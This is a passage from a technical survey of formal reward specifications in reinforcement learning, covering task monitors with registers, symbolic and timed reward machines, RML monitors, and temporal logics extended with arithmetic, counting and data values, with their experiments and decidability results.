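The designer gives each condition a degree, a number that is positive exactly when the condition holds. The degree of "reach q" is 1 minus the distance to q, the degree of "avoid the obstacle" is the distance to the obstacle, and the degree of the fuel condition is the remaining fuel. The monitor for the example has four states and four registers:

- x₁ stores the degree of "reach q" at the moment when the monitor counts q as reached.
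- x₂ stores the same for p.
- x₃ stores the smallest distance to the obstacle so far.
- x₄ stores the lowest fuel level so far.

The final reward is the smallest of the four numbers. Suppose the robot comes within 0.3 of q and within 0.2 of p, passes the obstacle at a distance of 0.4, and always has at least 1.5 units of fuel. The registers then hold 0.7, 0.8, 0.4 and 1.5, and the reward is 0.4. The robot can raise the reward by staying farther from the obstacle.

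Unlike a reward machine, a task monitor can offer a choice of transitions. A robot that passes within 0.9 of q could immediately count q as reached, with a degree of 0.1, or wait until it is closer. The policy makes this choice as part of its action.

The registers add memory by carrying numbers from one step to later ones, but this memory affects only how much reward the robot receives for a completed task. The only transitions that read the registers are those between consecutive subtasks, which require the reward for the earlier subtask to be positive. This condition tests whether the robot has completed the subtask, and a finite machine can store the result. A monitor's only cycles are transitions from a state to itself, so its states cannot count repeated events indefinitely. A finite reward machine that gave a reward of 1 for success could therefore express the same tasks, but without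 grading how well the robot did them. Donnelly and colleagues similarly observe that SPECTRL uses quantities to shape rewards, not to specify the task.

SPECTRL also gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. It ranks these attempts first by how far the robot got through the monitor's states, then by how close it came to leaving the last state it reached. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that this partial credit never reverses the order of two episodes that originally had different rewards.

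In the SPECTRL simulations, a robot had to visit up to five points in order within 40 steps. With SPECTRL, its success rate came close to 100% in every run with up to three points, and in four out of five runs with four or five. Two methods that chose actions from the environment state alone did poorly with three or more points. To visit three points, the robot had to return to its starting position and then leave it in a new direction. The mail robot has the same problem in the centre of its grid, and finite memory solves it. Without partial credit, SPECTRL also learned poorly on the longer tasks. None of the tests removed the registers while keeping the states, so they do not show how much the registers contributed.

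### Guards on the environment state

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, use numbers as guards. Their aim is to do without a hand-written labelling function. Each transition of a symbolic reward machine carries a formula about the environment state, such as

5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6

for "the robot is in the left inner office". The formulas use linear real arithmetic, which compares weighted sums of variables with constants. In each machine state, exactly one next state and reward must follow from any environment state, so the guards may not conflict and must cover every case.

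A symbolic reward machine has finitely many states and stores no numbers, so its product has the same form as an ordinary reward machine's. Krug and Neider point out that replacing each formula with a label, and adding a labelling function that evaluates the formulas, gives the ordinary setup. They trained agents on both kinds of machine with the same random seeds and got identical results. Having the formulas in the machine makes the conditions visible but does not let it express more tasks.

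These guards depend only on the state in which a step ends. Expressing "the robot has moved closer to the office" requires comparing two positions, so a guard cannot do it unless the environment state also includes the previous distance.

Writing the conditions as formulas also lets a program work out the numbers in them. Krug and Neider's algorithm LSRM starts from a machine with one state and trains an agent on it. When the environment gives a reward that the machine did not predict, LSRM saves the episode as a counterexample. It then uses a constraint solver to find a machine with as few states as possible that predicts the rewards in all saved episodes, and restarts training. The designer can supply just a template, such as b₁ ≤ x < b₂, and the solver finds values for b₁ and b₂.

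Krug and Neider tested this in an office where the robot had to visit two rooms and return to its starting point. With whole-number positions, LSRM found a machine that gave the right reward in every possible episode, and the agent learned an optimal policy. With continuous positions, LSRM placed the edges of the left inner office at about 4.99995 and 6.0005 instead of 5 and 6, so the learned machine was slightly wrong and the agent performed well but not optimally.

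No finite machine exists for the A-B-C task without a limit on N, so LSRM would have to keep adding states as larger values of N occurred.

The name "symbolic reward machine" also has an older meaning, from *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2022), in which guards and rewards are functions of the whole trajectory so far. Such a guard could count every letter the robot has collected, so this version has unlimited memory, but in the functions rather than in the machine's states. Krug and Neider object that suitable reward functions make the machine unnecessary.

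### Clocks and resets

*About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduces timed reward machines, which store numbers for later comparison. A timed reward machine has finite sets of states and clocks, and all clocks advance at the same rate. A transition can require a clock to be below, equal to or above a whole-number constant, and it can reset clocks to zero. Resetting a clock records the present moment, so a later transition can check how much time has passed since then.

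Suppose the mail robot has to deliver the mail within three time units of collecting it. The machine resets a clock x when the robot reaches the mail room. In u1, when the label contains o, the machine gives a reward of 1 if x ≤ 3 and 0 if x > 3, and the episode ends in both cases. A robot that walks straight back to the office arrives when x is 2.

Roy and colleagues also let the agent wait. Each action is a pair (d, a), which means "wait for d time units, then do a", and a itself takes one time unit. The machine can reward events and penalize time spent waiting.

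In one of their examples, an agent earns 5 for reaching a first location and 10 for later reaching a last one, with another location in between. Waiting costs 2 per time unit at the start, 1 at the first location and 4 at the intermediate one. Two agents follow the same route and wait for three time units in total. Both wait for two units at the start. One spends the remaining unit at the first location and the other spends it at the intermediate one. With γ = 0.9 and time in whole units, their returns are

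5 − 2(1 + γ) − γ³ + 10γ⁵ ≈ 6.4 and 5 − 2(1 + γ) + γ⁴(10 − 4) ≈ 5.1.

The exponents measure time instead of the number of actions. The second action begins at time 3, after a two-unit wait and a one-unit move. Waiting at the lower-cost location also delays the third action by one unit, but the lower cost outweighs the delay.

In this model, the environment does not change while the agent waits, so the probability of moving from s to s′ depends on the action a but not on the delay d. This is reasonable for a taxi on an empty grid, but one of Roy and colleagues' motivating examples is a car that slows down for three seconds to let a pedestrian cross. The model suits that example only if the designer models the pedestrian's movement separately.

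### Digital time and real time

With digital clocks, all delays and clock values are whole numbers. Let M be the largest constant in the guards. All clock values above M satisfy the same guards, so each clock needs only M + 2 values: 0 to M, and one for "more than M". With k clocks, the product therefore has at most |S| × |U| × (M + 2)ᵏ states. Roy and colleagues also cap each delay at M, and show that this cannot lower an episode's return if waiting is always penalized and the remaining return is positive throughout the episode.

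Digital clocks therefore need only bounded memory, and a program can unfold them into ordinary states. For the mail task, M is 3, so five states replace u1. The unfolded machine is an ordinary reward machine, provided its labels include the delay. A step now takes d + 1 time units, so the Q-learning update uses γᵈ⁺¹ in place of γ. With this change, Q-learning on the product converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions.

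In real time, delays and clock values can be any non-negative real numbers, which can allow better policies. In another example from the same paper, an agent makes two moves. The first earns a reward of 5 if the agent has waited beforehand, even briefly, and −10 otherwise. The second earns 7 if the total wait was less than one time unit, and −10 otherwise. Waiting earns −1 per time unit. The table lists the returns for γ = 0.9.

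| Wait before the first move | Return |
|---|---|
| 0 | −3.7 |
| 1 | −4.1 |
| 0.1 | 11.13 |
| Approaching 0 | approaching 11.3 |

An agent with digital clocks cannot earn a positive return here. With real-valued time, the agent can bring its return arbitrarily close to 11.3 by shortening the wait, but a wait of zero fails the first condition. It can therefore never reach 11.3, and no optimal policy exists. Roy and colleagues instead look for ε-optimal policies, whose return is within a chosen margin ε of the upper limit.

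### Finitely many regions

A simple way to approximate real time is to divide each unit into κ equal parts and treat the result as digital time. This multiplies the number of values per clock and the number of delays by about κ. With two clocks and κ = 10, the product has about a hundred times as many states, and the agent still cannot wait for less than 0.1 of a unit.

Roy and colleagues instead use regions, a construction from timed automata theory, where it also makes reachability decidable. A region is a set of clock values that satisfy the same guards now and will pass through the same sequence of guards as time passes. For clocks up to M, three facts determine the region: the whole-number part of each clock, whether its fractional part is zero, and the order of the fractional parts.

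The order of the clocks' fractional parts matters because it determines which clock reaches its next whole number first. For example, a guard might require x < 2 and y ≥ 1. If x = 1.2 and y = 0.5, waiting for 0.6 gives x = 1.8 and y = 1.1, which satisfies the guard. If x = 1.5 and y = 0.2, x reaches 2 when y is only 0.7, so no amount of waiting will satisfy the guard. The two cases are therefore in different regions, even though their whole-number parts are the same.

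A single clock with M = 3 has eight regions: the four values 0, 1, 2 and 3, the three gaps between them, and everything above 3. The number of regions is always finite, but it grows exponentially with the number of clocks.

Regions determine which transitions are possible, but not how much reward the agent receives, because penalties for waiting accumulate continuously within a region. Roy and colleagues therefore add corner points, the whole-number points on the edge of a region. The region containing x = 1.2 and y = 0.5 has the corners (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). When γ is close to 1, the return is almost a linear function of the times at which the agent acts, and a linear function takes its largest value at a corner, so the agent loses little reward by considering only times very close to corners.

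Each configuration in this product consists of a machine state, a region and one of the region's corners. The agent chooses a whole-number delay and whether to act at exactly that moment or in a neighbouring region, just before or after it. In the two-move example, it can choose a delay of "just over 0", which is unavailable with a digital clock and only approximated with time steps of 0.1. There are finitely many states and actions, so tabular Q-learning works.

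Roy and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is ε-optimal in real time, but only if episodes have limited length and the discount factor γ is close enough to 1. How close γ must be depends on ε, and the guarantee does not apply if a designer has already fixed γ at 0.9.

### Training with clocks

Waiting adds many actions, so Roy and colleagues extend counterfactual training (CRM) to clocks. After each real step, the algorithm computes the reward the machine would have given for other clock values and delays. Trying all combinations would be too slow, so the algorithm considers only clock values within a small distance of the real ones and delays that satisfy some guard. In the experiments, it kept the 15 experiences with the highest rewards.

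The experiments used two standard environments. In Taxi, which has 500 states, the agent picks up a passenger and takes them to a destination. In Frozen Lake, which has 64 states, it visits three goals on a grid while avoiding holes, and one action in five fails. Roy and colleagues averaged ten runs of 300,000 steps each. The counterfactual experiences led to clearly higher returns and shorter episodes with both kinds of clock.

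Agents with the corner-point method often earned more reward than those with digital clocks on tasks that required long waits. The difference was largest for a machine that required precise timing. Roy and colleagues also included agents with ordinary reward machines, but these agents could not wait, so that comparison shows the value of being able to wait and provides little evidence about the memory that clocks provide.

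The sizes of the products show what real time costs.

| Task and machine | Digital product | States visited | Real-time product | States visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, TRM1 | 51,000 | 1,050 | 1,402,500 | 3,148 |
| Taxi, TRM3 | 127,500 | 910 | 23,358,000 | 2,990 |
| Frozen Lake, TRM2 | 13,056 | 1,693 | 2,242,368 | 5,763 |
| Frozen Lake, TRM4 | 768 | 174 | 2,880 | 247 |

The real-time products are up to 183 times as large as the digital ones, but the agents visited at most about three and a half times as many states. Training never took more than six minutes. Roy and colleagues say the agents visited few states because no policy can reach most of the others. The table alone does not prove this, because an agent that has found a good policy also stops visiting states it could reach.

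In a final test, the taxi had to pick up its passenger after at least 12 time units, reach a green zone within the next 15, and reach the destination within another 15. An agent rewarded only at the end failed to learn the task reliably, but one that was also rewarded for meeting each time limit learned it. Both reward machines had the same clocks and guards, so the difference came from the intermediate rewards.

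### Binding a value to a variable

A clock can store only the time since a reset, whereas the reward machines of Donnelly and colleagues can store any value that occurs in an event. These machines use the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), which software engineers developed to check the behaviour of programs while they run.

An RML event is a list of named values instead of a simple label. For example, an event can have the name "b" and the value 3. The designer writes patterns that match events and can contain variables. The pattern b(n) matches any event with the name "b" and binds n to the event's value, which later parts of the specification can use.

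The designer combines such patterns into an expression called a term, which describes the event sequences that complete the task. After each event, the monitor rewrites the term to describe what still has to happen. The rewritten term is the machine's configuration, because it contains all the information the monitor keeps.

One of their examples requires event a, then event b with a value n, then c if n is greater than 2 or d otherwise. The monitor processes the events a, b(3) and c as follows.

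| Event | What still has to happen | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | a, then b(n), then c if n > 2, otherwise d | |
| a | b(n), then c if n > 2, otherwise d | currently false |
| b(3) | c | currently false |
| c | nothing | currently true |

If the value had been 2, the second event would have left d to be done. The verdict after each event is one of four:

- True means that the events so far satisfy the specification, and so will every continuation.
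- Currently true means that they satisfy it, but some continuation would not.
- Currently false means that they do not satisfy it, but some continuation would.
- False means that they do not satisfy it, and neither will any continuation.

The example ends with "currently true" because any further event would break the specification.

This example uses n only in a guard. The monitor compares n with 2 as soon as it reads n, and then only has to store whether c or d comes next. An ordinary reward machine could do the same with separate labels for "b with a value above 2" and "b with any other value".

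In another of their examples, the monitor does need to store a number. An agent moves north by some distance y and must then move south by the same distance, so the monitor has to keep y until the second move. If y has no upper limit, there are infinitely many possible terms. One RML pattern covers all the distances that a counting reward automaton would have to list one by one.

The agent trains on the product of the environment states and the terms that can occur. If there are infinitely many terms, tabular Q-learning is not guaranteed to converge. Donnelly and colleagues suggest feeding the stored numbers to a neural network, but note that this does not restore the guarantee. All their experiments use tasks with finitely many terms.

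### Numbers up to ten and a hidden monitor

Their main experiment uses the letter grid of Bester and colleagues, except that the A cell shows a number N between 1 and 10. The agent has to observe this number once, then B, then C, and then D exactly N times. The monitor stores N and subtracts 1 at each D.

The agent received a reward of 100 for completing the task and −40 for failing it. It also received 10 whenever the term changed and 2 for each new combination of environment state and term. The reward of 10 resembles Levina and colleagues' reward for getting closer, but here the agent cannot collect it by going back and forth, because the remaining task never returns to an earlier stage.

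Donnelly and colleagues compared an RML agent with two agents that used a counting reward automaton (CRA), one trained with plain Q-learning and the other with counterfactual Q-learning (CQL). For N up to 3, the RML agent learned faster than the CRA agent with plain Q-learning but slower than the one with CQL. For larger N, both CRA agents failed, while the RML agent learned the task for every N up to 10.

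The CRA agents failed because Donnelly and colleagues had built their automaton only for values up to 3, with transitions for A(1), A(2) and A(3) that add 1, 2 and 3 to the counter. They write that this limit was arbitrary and that any other fixed limit would cause the same problem for values above it. But seven more transitions would have covered every value in the test, so the experiment does not show a task that a CRA cannot express. Even an ordinary reward machine could handle the test with 31 working states: one before A, and ten each for waiting for B, waiting for C and counting down the Ds. The experiment does show that variables save the designer from listing values in advance, which matters more when the range is large or unknown.

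The comparison of learning speeds is also uncertain, because the agents received different rewards. The CRA gave 1 for each step of progress, −1 for failure and, with CQL, a bonus of only 0.1 for new combinations. Donnelly and colleagues used the same learning rate and exploration settings for all the agents, although these may not suit the different rewards equally well.

In a second experiment, Donnelly and colleagues tested whether the agent needs to see the term. They compared agents that see it with an agent trained in RMLGym, an earlier framework by Unniyankal, Belardinelli and colleagues (2023) that connects RML to reinforcement learning. RMLGym turns the monitor's verdicts into rewards but hides the monitor's configuration from the agent. Donnelly and colleagues fixed N at 1 and trained each agent for 1,000 episodes. The agents that saw the term learned to complete the task every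 time, with or without the extra reward for changes in the term. The RMLGym agent never became reliable, even though they had searched for the best settings for it.

Without the term, an agent next to C cannot tell whether to enter or avoid it, much as the mail robot cannot choose a direction in the centre of its grid without the machine state. N is fixed at 1, so the monitor has no varying number to store, and the result concerns the product rather than numeric memory.

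RML's flexibility makes its monitors harder to analyse. Under the definition of the four verdicts, a monitor should report "false" as soon as no continuation can complete the task, so it must solve a reachability problem after every event. Donnelly and colleagues write that the closure properties, decidability and exact class of tasks that RML monitors can express remain open. Closure means that combining two monitors, for example by requiring both tasks, always gives another monitor of the same kind. If all stored values can be bounded, a designer can avoid these questions by unfolding the monitor into a finite reward machine.

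## Adding numbers, data and nesting to temporal logic

Donnelly and colleagues left open which questions about monitors in the Runtime Monitoring Language are decidable. Temporal logic has a more complete theory. Every formula in LTLf compiles to a finite automaton. Extensions of LTLf add numbers, stored data and nested events, and for several of them, logicians have worked out when an algorithm can decide whether a formula is satisfiable. Researchers have built rewards from some of these extensions, but the versions they chose add less memory than a reader might expect from the notation.

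### Formulas on either side of the boundary

Let p, q and "finish" be events, and let b be the robot's battery level.

| Task | Formula | Finite automaton |
|---|---|---|
| p happens at least 5 times | F(p ∧ X F(p ∧ X F(p ∧ X F(p ∧ X F p)))) | yes, 6 states |
| p and q have happened equally often at the finish | LTLf has none | none exists |
| The battery is above 20 at the finish | F(finish ∧ b > 20) | yes, 2 states |
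| The battery is above its starting level at the finish | F(finish ∧ b > b₀), where b₀ stores the first reading | none exists if b can be any real number |

Only the second of the two counting tasks needs an unbounded counter. In the third task, a designer can treat "b > 20" as an event h that is true or false at each step, so the task can be written as the ordinary LTLf formula F(finish ∧ h). The fourth task requires the machine to remember the starting level, so it needs a separate state for each possible level.

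### Temporal logic with arithmetic

*Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Geatti, Gianola and Gigante, 2022) replaces the events of LTLf with first-order formulas over a theory, which fixes what the symbols mean. Linear integer arithmetic, for example, has whole numbers, addition and comparison, but no multiplication of variables. The resulting logic, LTLfMT, can also express conditions on databases or lists.

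Its most important addition is lookahead. The term ○x stands for the value of x at the next step, so a formula can relate values at different times. In the weak form used below, a condition containing ○x is true at the last step, where no next value exists. With lookahead, the battery task becomes

b₀ = b ∧ G(○b₀ = b₀) ∧ F(finish ∧ b > b₀).

The first part copies the starting level into b₀, and the second keeps b₀ constant. A similar formula counts. If at most one event happens per step, "deliver as many coffees as you collected letters" becomes

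c = 0 ∧ G(letter → ○c = c + 1) ∧ G(coffee → ○c = c − 1) ∧ G(¬letter ∧ ¬coffee → ○c = c) ∧ F(finish ∧ c = 0).

For the event sequence letter, letter, coffee, coffee, finish, c takes the values 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, and the formula is true. A monitor can compute b₀ and c, which the environment does not supply, because the formula determines each next value.

Geatti and colleagues prove that without lookahead, this extra power disappears and LTLf can express the same patterns of true and false conditions. Their example of what lookahead adds is the task "p happens at least at every even position", which LTLf cannot express. A two-state automaton can recognise this task, so it needs only finite memory. The coffee formula goes further, because no finite automaton can recognise it.

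### Searching for a satisfying run

A formula with two such counters can describe every step of a two-counter machine, so satisfiability of LTLfMT over the integers is undecidable. LTLfMT satisfiability is semi-decidable whenever the underlying theory is decidable. Geatti and colleagues added a search procedure to BLACK, a program that tests temporal formulas. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, BLACK encodes all runs of n steps in one formula without temporal operators. It passes this formula to an SMT solver, which looks for values that make it true. If a satisfying run exists, BLACK eventually finds one.

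The tests of BLACK covered 990 formulas built from five patterns, with a limit of five minutes per formula. One pattern describes a counter that starts at 0, rises by 1 at each step and eventually equals N. BLACK solved it for N up to 2,590. Another pattern is unsatisfiable because it requires N increasing positive numbers to have an impossibly small sum. BLACK solved it for N up to 57.

The search runs forever on other unsatisfiable formulas, such as G(x > 3) ∧ F(x < 2), even though a person can easily see the contradiction. At every length, the solver finds that x < 2 has not happened yet but could still happen later, so BLACK tries a longer run.

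*Decidable Fragments of LTLf Modulo Theories (Extended Version)* (Geatti, Gianola and colleagues, 2023) adds a rule that stops many of these searches. After each step, the procedure summarises what the run so far implies about the current values. In one example, x starts below 0 and never rises, y starts at 1 and rises at every step, and the formula requires x and y to become equal. After one step, the summary is x < 0 and y > 1. Both the summary and the list of conditions the run still has to meet are the same after two steps and after three. Continuing cannot achieve anything new, so the procedure abandons this line of search.

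The rule never discards the last satisfying run, so designers can apply it to any formula. The search is certain to end if the formula has only finitely many different summaries, a property that Geatti and colleagues call finite memory. They prove that five classes have it, provided the theory is decidable:

- formulas without lookahead
- formulas whose only temporal operators are F and X
- formulas with bounded lookback, in which chains of comparisons between values at different steps have a limited length
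- formulas over the real numbers whose repeated conditions only compare a variable with another variable or with a constant
- formulas over the integers whose repeated conditions are periodicity constraints, such as "x and y leave the same remainder when divided by 3"

Repeated conditions are those inside G or on the left of U. The battery formula has only one condition that relates different steps, ○b₀ = b₀, so it belongs to the fourth class. No finite automaton can recognise this task, but an algorithm can decide whether the formula is satisfiable. The coffee formula belongs to none of the five classes, because it repeatedly adds 1. The plain search is enough for that formula, since a run that finishes immediately satisfies it. If a designer adds conditions that make the formula unsatisfiable, the search may never end.

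### Rewards without lookahead

Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) use LTLfMT for rewards in *Do It for HER*. They leave out lookahead, partly to avoid undecidability and partly because they consider it "neither natural nor beneficial for reward specification". The second reason is debatable, since a delivery that may use at most ten points of battery is a natural task and requires comparing two battery readings.

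Their fragment makes conditions easier to write. In their warehouse example, a single formula requires the robot to be within a distance r of an object, the object's ID to be H123 and its weight to be below 10. The designer writes the formula, and the rest is automatic:

1. A program replaces each first-order condition with a letter, which gives an ordinary LTLf formula.
2. A standard tool translates this formula into a deterministic finite automaton.
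3. At each training step, an SMT solver tests the conditions on the current environment state, and the automaton reads the letters of those that hold.
4. The agent trains on the product of environment and automaton, with a reward for reaching an accepting state.

The solver replaces a handwritten labelling function. Like Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines, this method adds no memory, because the automaton is a simple reward machine.

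The first of the test tasks shows how little the automaton depends on the arithmetic. A car has to pass a checkpoint at (−0.2, −0.08) and then reach a goal at (a, b), each within a distance of 0.03:

F((x + 0.2)² + (y + 0.08)² < 0.03² ∧ X F((x − a)² + (y − b)² < 0.03²)).

If each condition is written as a single letter, this formula has the same form as the mail formula F(m ∧ X F o) and compiles to the same three states.

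Replacing conditions with letters can make the reachability check give the wrong answer, because the relations between the conditions are lost. G(x > 5) ∧ F(x < 0) becomes G r ∧ F s, which is satisfiable as an LTLf formula. Its automaton has a path to an accepting state through a label containing both r and s, but no value of x satisfies both conditions. A designer who checks only the automaton would wrongly conclude that the agent can earn the reward. The designer can use the solver to find which combinations of letters are possible, then delete all transitions that require an impossible one. With n conditions, this may take up to 2ⁿ queries.

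Impossible labels can also add states. In the second task, the car has to pass two checkpoints in either order before it reaches the goal. Five states are enough for this task, but the smallest automaton for the lettered formula has six. The extra state handles a car that is at both checkpoints at once, which is impossible because they are 0.4 apart.

### Learning from failed episodes

The car receives its reward only after completing the whole task, which it rarely does by chance early in training. Hindsight experience replay (HER), a training method from 2017, lets the car learn from failed attempts. If the goal is (0.2, 0.08) and the car stops at (0.1, 0), HER stores a copy of the episode with (0.1, 0) as the goal, so the copy counts as a success. A neural network that takes the goal as an input can transfer what it learns from this copy to other goals.

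To use HER, the training program must be able to identify the numbers that define the goal. A labelling function written as program code doesn't expose these numbers, but in a formula they are constants. The designer lists them with their values, such as a = 0.2, b = 0.08, and the training program can replace those values.

To complete a task with several stages, the agent must also reach the right automaton state. Olivieri and colleagues therefore define the goal as a pair of an environment state and an automaton state, one transition away from completing the task. HER copies the episode and replaces this goal with the episode's last pair. If the car never passed the checkpoint, that pair contains the initial automaton state, so the agent gets no practice at the final stage from the copy.

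Counterfactual training (CRM) fills this gap by copying the episode once for each automaton state, including the one in which the car has already passed the checkpoint. HER then gives each copy a substitute goal. An automaton with |Q| states yields 2|Q| artificial episodes for every real one, so the three-state automaton yields six.

Olivieri and colleagues compared four methods: plain training, CRM, HER, and the combination of CRM and HER. They ran each method 20 times on four parking tasks. The first two are the checkpoint tasks above. The other two have one and two checkpoints, but end with the car parked in a given spot, which requires

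|x − 0.18| + 0.2|y − 0.14| + 0.02|sin θ| + 0.02|cos θ − 1| < 0.0144,

where θ is the car's direction. A car exactly at the centre of the spot may therefore be up to about 33 degrees out of line.

Plain training failed on both of these harder tasks. CRM matched the best methods on the two checkpoint tasks but fell behind when the final position was hard to find. HER gave mixed results. The combination was the best method or close to it on all four tasks. Olivieri and colleagues report that only the combination learned the hardest task, but they also cite that task as an example of HER alone performing well, so the exact advantage of the combination there is uncertain.

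They also tested a robot arm with two joints. In the simplest task, the arm's hand must move left (x ≤ −0.19) and then come within 0.01 of a target. The second task adds a stop near the arm's base, and the third also halves the permitted distance, which quarters the target area. No method was best throughout, but the combination learned the first two tasks fastest.

### Truth values between 0 and 1

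Another way to make rewards less sparse is to measure how nearly a formula is true. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a version of LTLf in which every event and formula has a value from 0 to 1. The value of "not φ" is 1 minus the value of φ, and the value of "φ and ψ" is the smaller of the two values. F φ has the largest value that φ takes from the current step onwards, and G φ has the smallest.

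In the example of a pole balanced on a cart, the event "balanced" has the value (0.209 − |angle|)/0.209, or 0 if |angle| exceeds 0.209 radians. The designer gives the formula G balanced ("always balanced") a weight of 4. A register stores the smallest value of "balanced" so far, and the monitor multiplies it by the weight to get the reward.

| Angle | Value of "balanced" | Register | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
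| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 3.62 |
| 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 2.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 2.09 |

The register adds memory, because the second angle still affects the third reward, but it cannot count. Its values come from taking minimums, taking maximums and subtracting from 1, so if the events take m different values, a register can hold only those m values, the results of subtracting them from 1, and the constants 0 and 1. A program could therefore unfold the monitor into a finite reward machine. If the events are only true or false, the register can hold only 0 and 1.

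Adalat and Belardinelli prove that the number of monitor states grows only linearly with the size of the formula, whereas ordinary LTLf automata can grow doubly exponentially. But the monitor changes state without reading the events, so only its registers record what has happened, and the paper's product omits the registers. The reward in this product is therefore not Markovian, contrary to the paper's claim that a policy based on the product states is always sufficient.

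Suppose the register for G balanced holds 0.2. Tilting the pole to a value of 0.2 again does not lower the reward, so the agent can take risks to move the cart faster. If the register holds 0.9, the same tilt lowers every later reward. The agent cannot distinguish these situations unless it also sees the register.

The printed example monitor also appears to get the order of events wrong. For the subformula a ∧ F b, it combines the current value of a with the largest value of b so far, so the result is 1 when b happens before a and stays at 0 when a happens before b, which is the wrong way round. For F(a ∧ F b), a monitor should store the largest value of a so far and combine it with the current value of b. These monitors are worth testing on short sequences before they are used for ordered tasks.

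Adalat and Belardinelli ran experiments in 12 standard environments. In each, they compared the environment's own reward with a true-or-false monitor and a graded one. They measured task completion on a separate scale, averaged over training. The table lists six of the environments.

| Environment | Own reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
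| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Sokoban | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.2% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The graded monitor did better than the true-or-false one in 11 of the 12 environments, though often by less than two percentage points. The exception was Frozen Lake. On such grids, a graded event measures straight-line progress, which can lead an agent towards obstacles. The environment's own reward did best in nine of the 12 environments.

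The largest difference is on Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part pendulum up to a target height. This difference can't be attributed to grading alone, because the graded specification also rewards upward speed, which the true-or-false one omits, and gives the target height five times the weight.

### Signals and time windows

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes real-valued measurements over time and attaches time intervals to its operators. For example, G[0,10](x < 0.1) requires x to stay below 0.1 for the next ten time units. The formula's graded value, called robustness, is the smallest value of 0.1 − x in that period. If it is positive, the formula is true.

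*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses STL formulas as the events of a reward machine. The machine takes a transition when a formula's robustness passes a threshold. The labelling function reads the whole history of the episode instead of a single step, so it holds any extra memory.

In their examples, this memory is bounded. One event in a motorway simulation occurs when a car has been too close to another for the last 11 steps. An ordinary automaton can detect this with 11 states that count consecutive steps. The threshold doesn't increase the memory needed, since a robustness of at least 0.05 for the formula above is the same as x ≤ 0.05 throughout the period. Their version of STL cannot compare measurements taken at different times, so it cannot express "above its starting level".

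The agent sees the machine state but not how many steps it has been too close, although the next reward can depend on that number. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues suggest also showing the agent the robustness of short formulas, which supplies part of the missing information.

In the first experiment, an agent has to pick up a key and open a door. On a 12 × 12 grid, the agent with the reward machine reached an average reward of 0.98 in 27 steps, while one with neither machine nor formulas reached 0.20 in 926 steps. On a 7 × 7 grid, there was almost no difference. Each average is over five training runs. The task needs only a three-state machine with the events "has key" and "door open", so the result shows the benefit of the machine but provides little evidence about STL.

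The second experiment depends more on time windows. A cart with a pole has to visit a region on the left and then stay in one on the right. After reaching the left region, it earns 2 per step, and in the right region it earns 10. Some agents settled for the 2 and stayed on the left, with a total reward of about 800. The researchers added a second machine that ends the episode when

F[100,200] G[0,300](x < 0)

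is true, meaning that the cart has stayed on the left for 300 steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. With this rule, all ten training runs reached about 3,000. The size of the effect is surprising, because the formula cannot become true before step 400 of a 500-step episode.

### Counting inside a formula

Counting LTL, freeze LTL and CaRet add memory to temporal logic more directly. They come from research on logic and program verification, and Bester, Varricchione, Donnelly, Olivieri and their colleagues don't use them in their reward machines or monitors. For now, they mainly show what a reward language could express and which checks would still be possible.

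In *Counting LTL*, Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet (2010) attach conditions on the number of events to the temporal operators. The formula

F[#p ≥ 5] finish

requires a finish with at least five occurrences of p before it. Satisfiability is decidable if formulas only compare counts with constants. An automaton can stop counting once it reaches the largest constant, so these formulas remain regular. They are much shorter than their automata, since replacing 5 with 1,000,000 adds six digits to the formula and about a million states to the automaton.

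The formula F[#p = #q] finish compares two counts and is no longer regular. A counting reward automaton can still evaluate it, as in the task with letters and coffees. But Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet showed that satisfiability becomes undecidable once formulas can compare counts with each other.

This is because formulas can describe complete runs of any two-counter machine. Suppose events p and q increase and decrease a counter that starts and ends at zero. The counter is zero exactly when equally many ps and qs are still to come, so a formula can require F[#p = #q] end at every step where the machine tests the counter for zero. Requiring at least as many qs as ps from every step to the end keeps the counter from falling below zero. A second pair of events encodes the second counter in the same way.

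### Freezing a value

Freeze LTL stores data values. Demri and Lazić (2009), in *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata*, study sequences in which every step has an event and a value from an infinite set, such as an address. The operator ↓₁ stores the current value in register 1, and ↑₁ is true if the current value equals the stored one. For a robot that collects letters and later delivers them, the formula

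G(collect → ↓₁ X F(deliver ∧ ↑₁))

requires a later delivery to the address on every letter collected. If the robot collects letters for addresses 7 and 9 and delivers only to 7, the formula is false, because the condition fails for the second letter.

The formula uses one register, but a reward machine needs more than one because the condition applies separately to every letter, so the machine must store every address still waiting for a delivery. A deterministic machine with k registers cannot do this for k + 1 letters with different addresses. At least one address will be missing from its registers, and the machine cannot distinguish a delivery there from a delivery to an address that has never appeared. Demri and Lazić translate such formulas into alternating automata, which can run many copies of themselves at once, each with its own register, and require all the copies to succeed.

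For formulas with one register and only future operators, satisfiability on finite sequences is decidable. The proof translates the formulas into automata whose counters may increase by mistake at any time. These errors make zero tests unreliable, so the automata cannot simulate arbitrary programs. The worst-case computation time is still not primitive recursive, so it eventually exceeds even a tower of n twos, 2^(2^(2^…)), for formulas of size n. With a second register or with operators that refer to the past, formulas can simulate counters without errors, and satisfiability becomes undecidable. It is also undecidable for one register on infinite sequences.

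Freeze LTL compares values only for equality, so it can express "return to the address where you started" but not "finish with more battery than you started with".

### Matching calls with returns

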